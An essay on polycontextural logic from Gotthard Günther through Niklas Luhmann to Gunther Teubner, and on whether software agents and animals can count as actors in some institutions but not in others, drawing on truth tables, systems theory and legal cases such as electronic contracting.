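# Polycontexturality from Günther to Teubner and the plural attribution of agency to AI

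## Günther's logic of many standpoints, 1957–1979

Polycontexturality is a theory, first in logic and later in sociology and law, that the world contains many closed domains, each with its own yes-or-no distinction, and that no domain contains all the others. It bears on the question of whether one thing can be an actor for one observer and not for another without either observer being wrong. For example, a shepherd may treat a dog as able to make decisions, while a haulier treats the same dog as freight. Ordinary logic seems to require that at most one of them is right.

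Gotthard Günther (1900–1984) developed the logic of many standpoints. He was a German philosopher who worked for years at the University of Illinois among the early cyberneticists, who studied control and communication in machines and animals. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann later borrowed from the logic to describe modern society, and the legal scholar Gunther Teubner borrowed from it to argue that software agents and animals can be actors in one institution and not in another. Günther had a more abstract aim, which was to create a formal logic with room for more than one thinker. The project was under way by 1957, when he published *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* ("The Consciousness of Machines"), and he still called it unfinished in the 1970s.

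### Two values and the second thinker

Classical logic has two values, true and false, and every statement has one or the other. Logicians call this rule the excluded third, after the Latin *tertium non datur*. Negation switches between the two values, so negating a statement twice restores its original value.

Günther accepted all of this as a logic of things. He sets out his complaint most fully in *Cybernetic Ontology and Transjunctional Operations* (2004), a reissue of a 1962 paper. He argues that a two-valued logic describes the world only after someone has decided which of its values stands for what exists. If that value stands for the object, every term in the logic describes objects, and whoever is describing them is left out as an unknown. If it stands for the subject, as it did for the German idealists Fichte and Hegel, the thing outside thought disappears. Neither choice gives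 a world that contains both. Günther illustrates this with a joke in which a man asks a friend to pick up his wife at the steps of the Lincoln Memorial, and the friend says he couldn't because he found only her body standing there. Günther remarks that the friend was right in strictly objective language.

The problem gets worse with a second thinker. I can at least be the one who pictures the world, but in my picture you can only be a thing. *Physics is organized around transformations connecting contextures in a polycontextural world* (Falk, Eichler and colleagues, 2022) restates the point for physicists. One person can think about another who is thinking about a dog, but only within the first person's own logical setting.

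Günther sets out his positive proposal in *Cognition and Volition*, published in a short version in 1971 and in full in 1979. He argues that subjectivity is distributed over an I and a Thou who share an environment, rather than contained in one person. When I reflect on myself, I find a rather passive object of attention. When I look at you, I find a body and events that I attribute to a will other than mine. From your standpoint the roles are reversed, so you are the one who knows and I am the will in the environment. Günther holds that both descriptions are correct and that no single pair of values can accommodate both.

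### Contextures

The term "contexture", for a closed logical domain, came after the 1962 paper. Günther's *Life as Poly-Contexturality* (2018), an essay from 1973, starts from the most general alternative conceivable, that something either is or is not. A contexture is a domain with a uniform background whose limits are set by an excluded third that is equally general. Günther explicitly rejects narrower alternatives such as "guilty or not guilty", which covers only legal terms, though Luhmann would later build his theory on pairs of this kind. According to Günther, Western thought since Aristotle had assumed a single contexture, Being, with nothing outside it. He calls such a world mono-contextural and a world of many contextures poly-contextural.

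The definition implies that no process that begins inside a contexture can continue across its boundary, and most of the later argument relies on this. Günther applies it to minds. If my neighbour and I both count 1, 2, 3, 4, we count the same numbers, but our counting is two separate processes with separate origins. However far I count, my counting never crosses into my neighbour's mind. Each human mind is therefore a contexture, and so is the mind of every conscious animal.

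I do not see that the definition allows this step so easily.

 

A critic could reasonably object that the definition required the most general alternative conceivable, whereas minds qualify here only because nothing passes from one into another. Günther moves from generality to closure without an argument, even though closure is a much easier test to meet and most of the plurality in polycontexturality depends on it.

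Günther holds that every observable entity is an intersection of an unlimited number of contextures, which he illustrates with a drawing of straight lines crossing at all angles. Where two lines cross, one value may belong to one contexture and the second value to the other. The "yes" of one contexture is the same as the "yes" of another in the way that my 4 is the same as my neighbour's, but the two are not identical.

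Günther argues that linking two contextures takes a third, which describes the break between them. In the older tradition there was only one such break, between the physical and the spiritual, and so nothing to join the two sides. Falk and colleagues give an everyday example. I know some topic directly, and I also know it through watching you talk about it. A third contexture relates these two ways of knowing it and gives me an idea of how your view differs from mine. This third contexture has the same rank as the two it links, and others can mediate between it and them, which is why Günther says that nobody can stop at three contextures.

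The essay's epilogue comes closest to the question about actors. Günther writes that "something may be alive relative to one environment and dead relative to another". He treats life as depending on how many breaks between contextures run through a body, and counts the body's relation to its environment among them. He describes death as a gradual decrease in these breaks; the remark would be absurd if death were the moment a soul leaves the body. So his answer would be yes, at least for being alive. But he gives no example of such a thing, and no way to find out which environments are which.

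### The table for rejection

The formal part of Günther's logic dates from 1962. Any two values, with a negation that swaps them, form a small classical logic, so the three values 1, 2 and 3 give three such systems: 1-2, 2-3 and 1-3. In general, *n* values give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 systems, so four values give six and five give ten. In the 1979 text, Günther calls 1-3 the mediating system because it shares the value 1 with 1-2 and the value 3 with 2-3.

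Günther took his model for this from an experiment described by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, in which magnetised cubes shaken in a box form an elaborate structure. Each cube has two possible states, north pole outward or inward, and the shaking rearranges the cubes without changing these two possibilities. Günther likewise wanted to distribute whole two-valued systems while keeping each one intact, unlike probability theory, which adds fractional values between 0 and 1.

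With 1 for true and 2 for false, "and" and "or" differ only where the two inputs differ. Offered a 1 and a 2, "or" returns the 1 and "and" returns the 2. Both accept the choice. Günther asked what else could stand in the four rows of such a table. If one looks only at which rows are alike and ignores the particular values, there are fifteen patterns. Two values can fill eight of them. The other seven need a third or a fourth value, and an operation that uses one of these seven is a transjunction. The plainest kind leaves equal inputs as they are and answers unequal inputs with a value from outside the pair. Applied in all three systems at once, it gives this table:

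| | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p = 1** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **p = 2** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **p = 3** | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The 1962 paper prints the pattern for the pair 1-2 only, but it also contains a formula that can be used to check the whole table. The formula uses two functions, called *A* and *B* here. *A* picks the lower value in systems 1-2 and 2-3 and the higher value in 1-3, and *B* does the opposite in each system. The formula applies both functions to p and q, moves the result of *B* one step round the circle from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, and then combines the two results with *A*. For p = 1 and q = 2, *A* gives 1 and *B* gives 2, which moves to 3. Applying *A* to 1 and 3 then gives 3, which matches the printed value. The other eight cells match too.

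The 3 in the top row represents a rejection of the choice between 1 and 2, rather than a judgment of "true" or "false". Someone asked whether the number seven is awake or asleep would probably reject the choice in the same way. Günther calls such a value a rejection value. Which value has this role depends on the inputs. When the inputs are 2 and 3, the rejection value is 1, and 3 is one of the ordinary candidates.

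The function *B* ranks 2 above 1, 3 above 2, and 1 above 3, so the order is circular and no value is highest. Günther, following the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, calls such an order heterarchical. It is about as close as he comes to a formal model of standpoints with no highest member.

Günther's third value differs greatly from the one that the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz introduced around 1920. Łukasiewicz found support in Aristotle's remark about a sea battle tomorrow. It is neither true nor false today that the battle will happen, so the statement takes a value in between. Günther points out that there will still either be a battle or not, and everyone will know which by tomorrow night. Łukasiewicz's value therefore postpones the choice between true and false, while Günther's rejects it. This difference shows in their truth tables, where Łukasiewicz's "and" and "or" return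 only true or false when their inputs are true or false, but Günther's transjunction returns 3 when its inputs are 1 and 2.

Günther then identifies rejection with subjectivity. He says that to be a subject is to stand apart from every pair of predicates that might describe a thing, and he cites the Upanishads, which describe the soul only as "not this and not that". A value that rejects a system also stands outside it, and so separates the system from an environment. He distinguishes degrees of rejection, in that a thought rejects only in part, since it accepts the either-or of its content but is not itself that content, whereas a person rejects the alternative altogether. Self-awareness requires two different rejection values, and hence a fourth value, because a self-aware system must distinguish its outer environment from an inner one made up of its own reflections.

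### What a machine could have

Günther meant his equation of subjectivity with rejection for engineers. In 1962 he proposed that when a cyberneticist says a system behaves like a subject, this should mean only that the observed events have, wholly or in part, the structure of a transjunction, and should imply nothing about what a subject is in itself. On these terms he set no limit to the behaviour a machine might reproduce, and he thought computer theorists might one day succeed completely. Yet he called it "arrant nonsense" to say that such a computer is alive or conscious. The computer and a human would be alike only in appearance. Human self-awareness came from billions of years of evolution that no personal mind directed, whereas self-aware designers would have made the machine quickly, with other methods and materials.

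The definition is too broad to serve as a test of subjectivity. A circuit that looks up the nine cells of the table above performs a transjunction, but hardly anyone would call it a subject. Günther partly accepts this consequence. He finds very rudimentary formal features of subjectivity even in von Foerster's box of cubes, but adds that the box cannot distinguish an inner environment from an outer one. The requirement of two environments therefore keeps the definition from being empty, but the 1962 paper postpones explaining how that distinction works.

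By the 1970s Günther required more of a subject. He writes in *Cognition and Volition* that existing computers are not aware of the difference between their own operations and what those operations are about, and that they do not refer to other things, let alone to themselves. A subject must will as well as know, and Günther treats these as one activity seen from two sides. The environment determines what the subject knows but leaves open what it wills, so in willing the subject has to supply the order itself. His example is Buridan's ass, which in the medieval argument stands exactly midway between two equal bundles of hay. Nothing outside the ass settles which bundle it will eat, yet it still eats. Günther says a decision is as fully caused as an avalanche, but the causes have passed through an image of the world and gained structure.

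A program could break the tie by picking a bundle at random, so breaking the tie cannot be enough. Günther requires that the system's own organisation force it to act when the environment gives no direction, but he does not say how an observer would recognise this from outside. He judged that even the Illiac IV, one of the most powerful computers then being built, imitated only the mechanisms of a world without subjects, because nobody had a theory of subjectivity that could be turned into an algorithm. This judgement concerns the early 1970s and leaves open what a later machine might do.

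### Whether two values are enough

Logicians had an obvious objection to Günther's project, which was that two values are enough because things are always either so or not so. Günther replied in 1973 that this is true but misses the point. Any two items in the world share some contexture, in which a two-valued logic describes how they are related. But each item may also belong to contextures that the other does not, and a description of what they share leaves those out. He added that for any two items in a contexture, there is always some third item that the contexture excludes.

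The reply concedes a lot. If every comparison is two-valued, an opponent can avoid a third value by specifying what each statement is relative to. "This is alive relative to environment A" is then true, and "this is alive relative to environment B" is false. The same method works for transjunction. "When p is 1 and q is 2, the result is 3" is an ordinary true sentence, and nine such sentences cover the whole table.

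Falk and colleagues consider a version of this objection, in which ordinary predicate logic simply adds a place for the subject, as in "X thinks that Y is wrong". They answer that whoever fills in X and Y and judges the sentence is then the real subject, and X and Y have become objects. That is a fair description, but it also applies to Günther's tables, since their reader surveys all three systems from a single standpoint. Günther seems to have known this. He wrote in 1973 that the many-valued scheme is a grid for plotting how contextures are positioned relative to one another, and that no one could think in it as a logic because every mind remains two-valued.

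The dispute is therefore about whether an objective description of a subject leaves anything out, rather than about what two values can express. That is a philosophical question, which no truth table can settle. Günther had already granted in 1962 that one may describe a subject in objective terms without limit, but he held that one has then described it as an object. Relative statements are enough to let both the shepherd and the haulier be right. Günther also claims that no neutral party keeps the list of who is right relative to what, though he asserts this more than he proves it. He adds that an observer may reject the question "actor or not?" instead of answering it.

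Günther also left no calculus with which to prove it. He called the 1962 paper a first attempt with considerable shortcomings. In it he omitted the rules for combining patterns into larger compounds, and he described the search for a separate meaning for the fifth and every later value as hopeless, which is one reason he shifted his attention from values to patterns. Neither that paper nor *Cognition and Volition* gives rules for inferring one formula from others. Günther also miscounted some of the routes through the grid. Each step down the grid either repeats a symbol or adds a new one. He correctly counted 126 routes to the place with ten symbols, five of them distinct, but for twenty symbols with eleven distinct he gave 184,756, where the same rule yields 92,378.

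The slip is easy to correct, but supplying the missing rules would be hard. Günther left a critique of the single standpoint, along with some well-made tables. According to Falk and colleagues, sociologists and theorists of cognition have often used his ideas, while natural scientists have done little with them.

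## Luhmann's use of the logic to describe society, 1984–1997

Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) was the best known of the sociologists who used Günther's ideas, which he adopted without the truth tables. He had trained as a lawyer. The biographical essay *Niklas Luhmann* traces that choice to the decay of social order in the 1930s and 1940s, and adds that he never gave law an exalted position in his social theory. He gave no other field such a position either, and his main books, *Soziale Systeme* (1984) and *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft* (1997), describe a modern society without a top or a centre.

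### Communications instead of people

In Luhmann's theory, society consists of communications, not people. *Unlocking Luhmann* (Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito 2021), a glossary of the theory, divides a communication into three selections: information, utterance and understanding. One person selects a piece of information, such as that it is raining, and a way and a reason to utter it. Another person then distinguishes the information from the utterance, perhaps by thinking "she says so because she wants to stay at home". That counts as understanding even if the guess about her motive is wrong. We can also learn something from a rumbling stomach, but we cannot hold the stomach responsible for uttering it, so there is no communication.

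A communication vanishes as soon as it happens, and a social system lasts only while further communications take up earlier ones. Luhmann calls this autopoiesis, a term he borrowed from the biologist Humberto Maturana, who used it to describe how cells come only from other cells. Minds work in a similar way with thoughts. No thought passes into a conversation as a thought, just as no counting passed from one of Günther's neighbours to the other. People and their thoughts therefore belong to society's environment rather than to society itself, although society would stop without people.

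Law, science and the economy are function systems within society, each with its own code. A code has two values and excludes a third, so one negation leads from legal to illegal. A system also needs what Luhmann calls programs, such as the statutes and permits that judges consult, to determine which value applies.

Suppose a factory releases 40 kilograms of zinc into a river in one day, under a permit that allows 50. In law, the release is legal. In the economy, it matters through payment or non-payment. The factory might pay a charge on each kilogram, while the fishery downstream has no trout left to sell and receives nothing. In science, the release becomes the subject of a claim, such as that this much zinc kills trout, and the claim is true or untrue. None of these results determines another, so the release can be legal and cheap even if the claim about the trout is true. The zinc itself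 stays in the river, and law, the economy and science contain only a permit file, an invoice and a journal article about it.

### What Luhmann took from Günther

Luhmann states the debt most directly in a foreword he wrote in 1989 for the glossary by Baraldi and colleagues, where he says that the world "can be described only as polycontextural". He argues that society contains no uncontroversial place from which to describe it, and that no single method of description is the right one. He denies that this means anything goes. A theorist may start almost anywhere, but each choice narrows the next, and theorists owe their readers an account of how they built the description so that others can observe it in turn. The foreword to the English edition of Luhmann's *Social Systems* (1995) connects this to cybernetics, whose models had for some time not relied on the fiction of an external observer.

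The rejection value is the more technical of the ideas Luhmann borrowed from Günther. If the fishery sues and brings the biologist's article to court, the judge may believe every word of it and still hold that the release was legal. The article's claims are assessed as true or untrue, and "legal" is a value outside that pair. Baraldi and colleagues report that Luhmann used Günther's term for this relation, in which each function system's code works as a rejection value towards another's. The rejected code stays valid in its own field, so the judgment doesn't make the article any less true. Pires (2010), in *Polycontextural Ontology and Luhmann's Concept of World*, interprets Günther's rejection value in a way that suits this use, as negating the "completeness and self-sufficiency" of a pair of values.

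However, Luhmann's account fits Günther's formal scheme only loosely. Günther's simplest transjunction goes outside the offered pair of values only when its two inputs differ, whereas the court goes outside true/untrue even if everyone agrees that the article is true. Günther's mediating system also depends on shared values, and Luhmann's codes share none. Three codes have six values, from which Günther's formula would produce fifteen two-valued systems, but twelve of these would be mixed pairs that Luhmann doesn't use, such as legal/untrue. Luhmann adopted the idea of refusing a choice without the calculus. He also dropped the third contexture that was supposed to describe the break between two others, so he needed another way to connect his closed systems.

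### Who counts as an actor

If society consists of communications, actors cannot be its basic parts. Luhmann treats action as something an observer ascribes. When several outcomes were possible, an observer can attribute the selection of one to a system, which makes it that system's action, or to the system's environment, which makes it something the system experienced. Suppose heavy rain makes a factory's holding tank overflow. The engineers may describe the spill as something that happened to the plant, while a court may describe it as something the company did by building too small a tank. Baraldi and colleagues state that what counts as experience from one point of view can count as action from another, and that an attribution of action reflects the observer's view, not how the observed system reproduces itself.

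People attribute actions to solve a practical problem that Luhmann calls double contingency. Two parties each depend on what the other does, but must act without knowing what the other will choose. If both waited for certainty, neither would act. The deadlock ends when one of them treats something the other did as a chosen utterance, and so has something to reply to.

In Luhmann's theory, the concept of the "person" helps people know whom they are replying to. Hippe's (2024) Darmstadt philosophy dissertation, *Transklassische maschinelle Systeme*, explains the person as an address for communication, consisting of the limits on behaviour that others attribute to an individual. For example, a colleague whom everyone expects to arrive late and object to the budget is, as a person, that set of expectations. Her thoughts belong to her mind, which is a different system.

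Minds and communications nevertheless depend on each other. Luhmann calls this lasting mutual influence between closed systems structural coupling. In his terms, each system "irritates" the other, but each determines its own response. A remark may set off a train of thought, for example, without determining its content. Language is the main means of coupling between minds and society.

Luhmann accepted organisations as actors, most likely because they are made of decisions and communications. Amato, writing on Luhmann's sociology of law, describes them as decision-making systems and places them between face-to-face encounters and function systems. People understand a decision as a choice that could have gone the other way, so they attribute it to whoever made it. If the factory's owners announce that the company has decided to build a larger tank, others know whom to thank or sue. The economy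 as a whole makes no decisions, and nobody can address it. Every communication also involves meaning in Luhmann's sense, to which he thought machines had no access.

### The place kept open for computers

Luhmann used "meaning" for a way of selecting that keeps the unchosen possibilities in view. Someone who says "legal" leaves "illegal" available to the next speaker, who may appeal. In a 1971 text that Hippe quotes, Luhmann writes that selection may neutralise the alternatives but must not wipe them out. He contrasts this with the "destruction" of complexity, computer jargon that he thought accurate for machines. He was therefore objecting to how machines select, and did not say that only living things could handle meaning.

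By 1997 Luhmann was more cautious. In *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft* he called the computer the only visible alternative to the coupling between consciousness and communication. Computers are manufactured and programmed, he wrote, but their workings are opaque to both minds and communication, and still affect both. He asked what would follow if computers could construct a reality of their own and couple it to minds and to society. He thought it a mistake to ask whether they resemble minds or could outdo them, and he set aside whether their internal operations count as communications. Since he could not tell what would follow, he recommended that every theory of society leave an *Unbestimmtheitsstelle*, an undetermined place, for the answer.

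Hippe tries to fill that place. In the same book Luhmann had called computers trans-classical machines, after Günther's idea of a cybernetic machine that would respond to meaning as well as to physical causes. Hippe argues that the label fits only adaptive systems based on machine learning, not ordinary programs with fixed steps. In her view even adaptive systems calculate rather than communicate, and written formal language, above all program code, couples them to society. But she disagrees with Luhmann about meaning. Developers program according to their expectations, which Luhmann himself classed as forms of meaning, and the program then gives the system a limited range of options to select from. She calls these selections "proto-contingent" because she thinks that training towards a goal fixed in advance falls short of full contingency, in which a selection is neither necessary nor impossible.

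The developers' expectations prove little, since a railway timetable also embodies expectations and does not handle meaning. The range of options is better evidence, because a system that holds several continuations open no longer fits the picture of a machine that erases whatever it does not choose. It would still have to keep the unchosen options available for later steps, and systems differ in this. Hippe defended the dissertation in July 2021, before chatbots came into general use, so her cases are not the ones a reader would now think of first.

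Others in Luhmann's tradition have moved towards treating machines as partners in communication, and Hippe reports two of them. Elena Esposito, who co-wrote the glossary, doubted in 2001 that computers could take part. By 2017 she accepted learning algorithms as partners. She called this artificial communication because users deal with a manufactured thing that understands none of the content, rather than with its maker. Florian Muhle starts from the idea of the person as an address for communication. He finds that people can personify humanoid robots, which gives society "technical addresses" beside the personal ones. Muhle's answer follows most directly from Luhmann's account of attribution, which does not depend on what happens inside whatever is addressed. Its difficulty is that, although a human can distinguish a robot's information from its uttering, the robot cannot do the same for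 the human if Esposito is right about understanding.

### Whether a code can be a contexture

Günther would probably have objected to Luhmann's use of the word "contexture" for function systems. In *Negation and Contexture*, a later edition of an older text, Günther (2018) distinguishes a universal contexture from mere contexts. His examples of mere contexts are guilty or not guilty in criminal law, healthy or sick in biology, and conservative or progressive in politics. Luhmann treats law, medicine and politics as function systems.

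A defender of Luhmann could reply that law's code extends far beyond courtroom vocabulary, because lawyers can apply it to any event, including a zinc spill, a kiss or a scientific article. Baraldi and colleagues provide the premise for this reply, that a function system processes every possible object through its code, but they do not offer it as an answer to Günther. Neither does Jansen in "Zweiwertigkeit und Mehrwertigkeit" (*Zeitschrift für Theoretische Soziologie*, 2014). He states that calling an act illegal opens a new contexture, citing in support the essay in which Günther excludes guilty or not guilty. Jansen relies on a looser phrase in that essay, by which a contexture is any "logical domain of a strictly two-valued structure". Taken alone, this phrase would admit every yes-or-no question.

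The reply is only partly supported. *Diskontexturalitäten* (Kaehr 1994), a critique by a logician who developed Günther's work, quotes a definition in which Günther also requires unlimited room for content. Law meets that requirement because it can apply to any event. But the alternative between legal and illegal is still not the most general one, since a spill has to happen before a court can call it illegal.

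Among the function systems, however, no code outranks the rest. A biologist can test whether the inspector's figure of 40 kilograms is true, and a court can rule that the biologist trespassed to collect her samples. The codes are closed but lack the greatest generality. Günther had accepted the same limitation when he counted each human mind as a contexture, so if minds qualify, Luhmann's codes do too. But the claim that society is polycontextural then depends on how courts, markets and laboratories work, and Günther's argument about Being and Nothingness does not support it.

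### One observer or several

Kaehr also objects that theories like Luhmann's formally assume a single observer. This observer can observe something, then observe that observation, and so on, but only one step at a time. For two standpoints to reveal each other's limits, two observers of equal rank would have to observe at the same time. Kaehr grants that Luhmann's later writings spread observers over time and across social space, but he replies that space and time themselves depend on observation, so this moves the problem without solving it.

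Kaehr illustrates the alternative with the familiar drawing that can be seen as a vase or a face. Seeing the vase and seeing the face are two positions, and a third registers the switch from vase to face. A viewer can also start with the face, which adds the reversed pair and the switch from face to vase. A sixth position relates the two switches, and only there does the description no longer depend on where the viewer began. Kaehr admits that no generally accepted logic could yet meet this demand, and he offers polycontextural logic as a candidate. His charge also applies to the river example, where law, the economy and science were all at work on the same day but a single narrator set them side by side. Luhmann's advice to expose one's method to other observers is sensible, but it still includes them one after another.

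Jansen reaches a similar result by elimination, asking where a second system, B, could go if the first system is A and its environment is not-A. If B is the same as A, there is only one system. If B belongs to not-A, it is something that A has constructed. If B is unrelated to both, there are two sealed worlds, and Jansen holds that these collapse into one because they have the same structure. This last step is doubtful, since Günther's two neighbours go through the same numbers and are still two. But sealed worlds have no relation to each other, so Jansen's main point, that the scheme has room for only one reflecting position at a time, still holds.

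Jansen does not think structural coupling helps. A coupling is supposed to join two systems, but some system has to observe it, and it looks different from each side. The person likewise splits into one person for the mind and another for communication. For the question of agency, this is less of a problem than Jansen suggests. If agency depends on who attributes it, the company that a court fines and the company that a customer complains to may well differ as addresses. But Luhmann has no grounds for saying that they are the same company.

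Jansen concedes that Luhmann's account of society is not purely two-valued, because it borrows Günther's polycontexturality. He objects to its foundation, the distinction between system and environment. He proposes letting each act of distinguishing open a further two-valued domain instead of tying it back to the system that drew the distinction. Anything can then be a contexture if it appears in some situation as a position from which things are judged, and his examples are states, religions, animals and machines. Jansen accepts that the distinction bourgeoisie/proletariat ranks no higher in such a theory than warm/cold. Sociologists would have to find out case by case which distinctions matter, and whether a machine is among the parties that draw them.

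## Teubner on software agents and animals as actors, 1997–2007

Gunther Teubner came to polycontexturality through a problem about the sources of law. Lawyers usually picture law as a hierarchy in which a contract binds because a statute allows it, and a statute binds because a constitution does. In *The King's Many Bodies*, Teubner (1997) pointed to rules that don't fit this hierarchy. Multinational companies write contracts that they put under no country's law, and they send their disputes to private arbitrators, who treat earlier awards as precedents. Lawyers call the resulting law, which no state made, *lex mercatoria*, the law of merchants. Teubner suggested that a "polycontextural" law, which he described as "a law without a unifying perspective", might replace the hierarchy, and he cited Günther's *Life as Poly-Contexturality*.

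In *After Privatization*, Teubner then used polycontexturality to criticize the division between public and private. He asked whether a research project is public or private, and remarked that the relationship between doctor and patient is more than a market transaction under government regulation. Liberals and Marxists had argued over whether private law should follow the market or the state, and he summed up their quarrel as *tertium non datur* (there is no third option). He rejected the choice and proposed that private law respond to health, education, art and other fields, each on its own terms. A footnote credits the concept to "G. Gotthard", giving Günther's first name as his surname. The word later appeared in the titles of Teubner's books. His *Contracting worlds* was published in the Italian collection *Diritto policontesturale* (1999) and the Portuguese collection *Direito, Sistema,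 Policontexturalidade* (2005).

In the 1997 essay, Teubner used Günther's logic as well as the word. His example was technical standardisation. Suppose a committee is writing a standard for crane hooks. Its engineers first argue about whether a certain steel will hold two tonnes. Then the members set aside the question of truth and discuss what a thicker hook would cost, or who would pay if it broke. Teubner interprets this setting aside as Günther's rejection value, and he calls bodies that work with several codes "linkage institutions". They partly fill the gap Luhmann left when he dropped the third contexture, because the results of one closed system reach another through them. But Teubner adds that such bodies still work with "manageable binary distinctions". The members decide whether to apply a code and, if so, which side of it applies. Two successive yes-or-no questions are enough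 for that, so it is hard to see what Günther's tables contribute.

Teubner (2007) makes his best-known argument for plural agency in *Rights of Non-humans*, a lecture at the European University Institute near Florence. He sets out three theses on software agents and animals without mentioning polycontexturality, citing Günther or using his logic. The same is true of the nearly identical article he published in 2006.

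### Why people treat things as partners

The lecture opens with a 1522 case in which the church court at Autun in Burgundy summoned the rats of the diocese for eating the barley crop. The court appointed a local jurist, Barthélemy Chassenée, to defend them, and he cited the Bible, Virgil and Aristotle, among others. He won on procedure, because the court could not settle how much time the rats should have to appear. It adjourned indefinitely and gave judgment for them by default. Teubner takes the story from the legal scholar William Ewald, who counts more than two hundred well-recorded animal trials between the ninth and nineteenth centuries.

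Augsberg points out in *Der Anthropozentrismus des juristischen Personenbegriffs* (2016) that trained lawyers conducted these trials, mostly in northern France, which was then among the most legally advanced parts of Europe. The trials were therefore not village superstition. He also notes that the legal historian Eva Schumann doubts the records of trials against vermin, which would include the one at Autun. Her doubts do little to weaken Teubner's argument, since he needs the trials only to show that law once had many more actors than it has now.

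Economists say that societies personify nonhuman things because it saves transaction costs, and lawyers say that it lets a church or a company outlive its members. Teubner adds a reason that applies whenever people deal with something whose inner workings they cannot see. If they treat it as an actor, they stop asking what causes its behaviour and start asking how it will respond. They remain uncertain about it, but they can act, watch the reaction and draw conclusions.

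Suppose a clerk at a paper mill negotiates with a wholesaler's purchasing program. He cannot read its code, so he treats it as a black box, whose inner workings he can ignore as long as he can observe what it does when he changes his offer. He also presumes double contingency, taking the program to be choosing just as he is. Finally, he presumes that he can address it, so when he offers a price of €4.20 a ream and €3.90 comes back, he reads that as a reply. Teubner calls all three presumptions fictions, and the clerk can rely on them without believing any of them.

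Teubner grants that personification is only one way to deal with uncertainty and works only under certain conditions. The clerk's case suggests that it might help when the other side's behaviour depends on one's own and is too hard to model causally. The weather is at least as opaque as a purchasing program, but a farmer gains nothing by negotiating with it, because it does not depend on what the farmer does. Nobody needs to bargain with a thermostat either, because a causal model of it is easy to build.

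### Actants and hybrids

Luhmann accepted organisations as actors but went no further. Teubner thinks this limit is arbitrary because Luhmann had already made action a matter of attribution, which leaves no compelling reason to exclude a program or an ape. Teubner's second thesis is that people already personify such non-humans and that politics will have to do so too.

Teubner took the term "actant" from Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, who used it for anything that makes a difference to what others do. Augsberg quotes the central passage from the German version of Teubner's article, whose title pairs electronic agents with great apes. An actant needs no reflection, experience, empathy or understanding, and it need not even be able to communicate. Teubner keeps a single requirement, double contingency, which makes his test stricter than Latour's. A program that picks among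 offers passes, and so does a dog that may or may not come when called. Early in the lecture Teubner also asks about plants, landscapes, languages and cultures, which would presumably fail because they make no choice that anyone could wait for.

Some dealings require an actant to do more than choose. An ape cannot plead in court, for example. In such cases, Teubner argues, the actant can join with humans in a hybrid, an association whose members act for the association and not for themselves. In one of his two main cases, animal rights, humans act as agents for the animal's interests. In the other, electronic contracting, computers act as agents for the humans.

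His main legal evidence for electronic agents is American. Section 14 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states, provides that two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did or the terms they reached. By early 2007, forty-eight states and territories had enacted it. If the mill replaced its clerk with a program, the two programs could agree overnight on 500 reams at €4.05, and under such a rule the contract would bind both companies.

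The rule shows that the law can recognize an agreement that no human specifically made, but it does not make either program a party. In their comment on section 14, the drafters derive the necessary intention from the programming and use of the machine, and so attribute it to humans. But in their comment on the definition of an electronic agent, they allow that software might come to act autonomously and not just automatically, and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly.

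Teubner also draws on German rulings about software errors. A seller who makes a slip in stating or sending an offer can usually rescind it, but one who has miscalculated the price must usually honour it. The courts have applied the same distinction to software. In January 2005 the Federal Court of Justice let an online shop rescind the sale of a laptop for €245, because an employee had entered €2,650 and the software had garbled the figure while transferring it to the website. If the program had calculated €245 from the wrong data, the shop would normally have had to deliver the laptop. One can read this in Teubner's favour, with a program that calculates a price treated like a person making a decision, and a program that passes the price on treated like a messenger. However, German courts drew the same distinction for people working with pencil and paper, so they did not need to recognise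 a new actor to apply it to software.

### Are hybrids only people with tools?

A critic could say that a wholesaler with a purchasing program is no more a new actor than a carpenter with a hammer. Augsberg raises a related doubt, writing that hybrids at first sight come down to representation, which is already well established in law. When a guardian acts for a child, for example, nobody treats the two as a new, combined actor.

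Teubner replies that a hybrid can become an actor in its own right, much as a company does. When directors sign a purchase contract for a company, people understand that the company is the buyer, and Teubner thinks the members of a hybrid act for it in the same way. Augsberg accepts that this is where the theory goes beyond ordinary representation.

The comparison with companies sets a high standard, though, because Teubner names two conditions for a collective actor. A chain of communications must produce a description of itself, and others must attribute acts to the entity described. A company meets both, since it has a name, an address and minutes of its meetings. The wholesaler and its program have no common name apart from the wholesaler's, and the mill will send its invoice to the wholesaler. The company is still the one deciding, although the program has changed how it does so.

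The difficulty is greater with animals because of how Teubner defines an actor. He writes in a footnote that if someone acts on behalf of an entity, the actor is that entity and not its representative. By this definition, the ape is the actor, the animal-protection society is its representative, and the hybrid has no role. So the critic seems to be right about most hybrids, at least until some association of people and machines acquires a name under which others deal with it.

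The objection is weaker against actants. Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2009), who edited a review of the literature on rights for new entities, describe an "accountability gap" that arises because software agents and robots operate at a growing distance from the people behind them. They suggest that law could close the gap in some contexts by addressing the entity itself. A hammer creates no such gap, because whoever holds it knows where it will land. A critic can answer that the gap is a reason to create an actor but doesn't prove that one exists. But Teubner holds that actors exist by attribution, so no further proof is needed once an institution has a reason to make the attribution and makes it.

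### One collective or many

Teubner thanks Latour for commenting on his text, but the two differ about what an actant joins. Teubner quotes Latour's description of political ecology as "collective experimentation on the possible associations between things and people", and takes it to mean that new actors enter a single collective. Teubner's third thesis is that they enter many, and that their properties differ greatly between them. International politics, for example, treats a territory as a state once it can organise itself to communicate collectively, and the market makes firms out of what would otherwise be bundles of contracts. The difference remains even though Latour writes of "associations" in the plural, because people who experiment together need some common way to record the results, and Teubner's thesis leaves no place for one.

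The purchasing program illustrates Teubner's point. In the market, suppliers treat it as a bargaining party and adjust their prices in response. In law, its agreements bind the wholesaler, but it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. In politics, it has no interests that a political party could court. A computer scientist who tests it for faults looks for the causes of its output and does not ask who acted.

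The history of labour unions supports the thesis better than any program could. Unions called strikes and pressed demands as political actors before the law recognised them. For years, they were therefore actors in politics but not in law, and neither politicians nor judges were wrong by their own standards.

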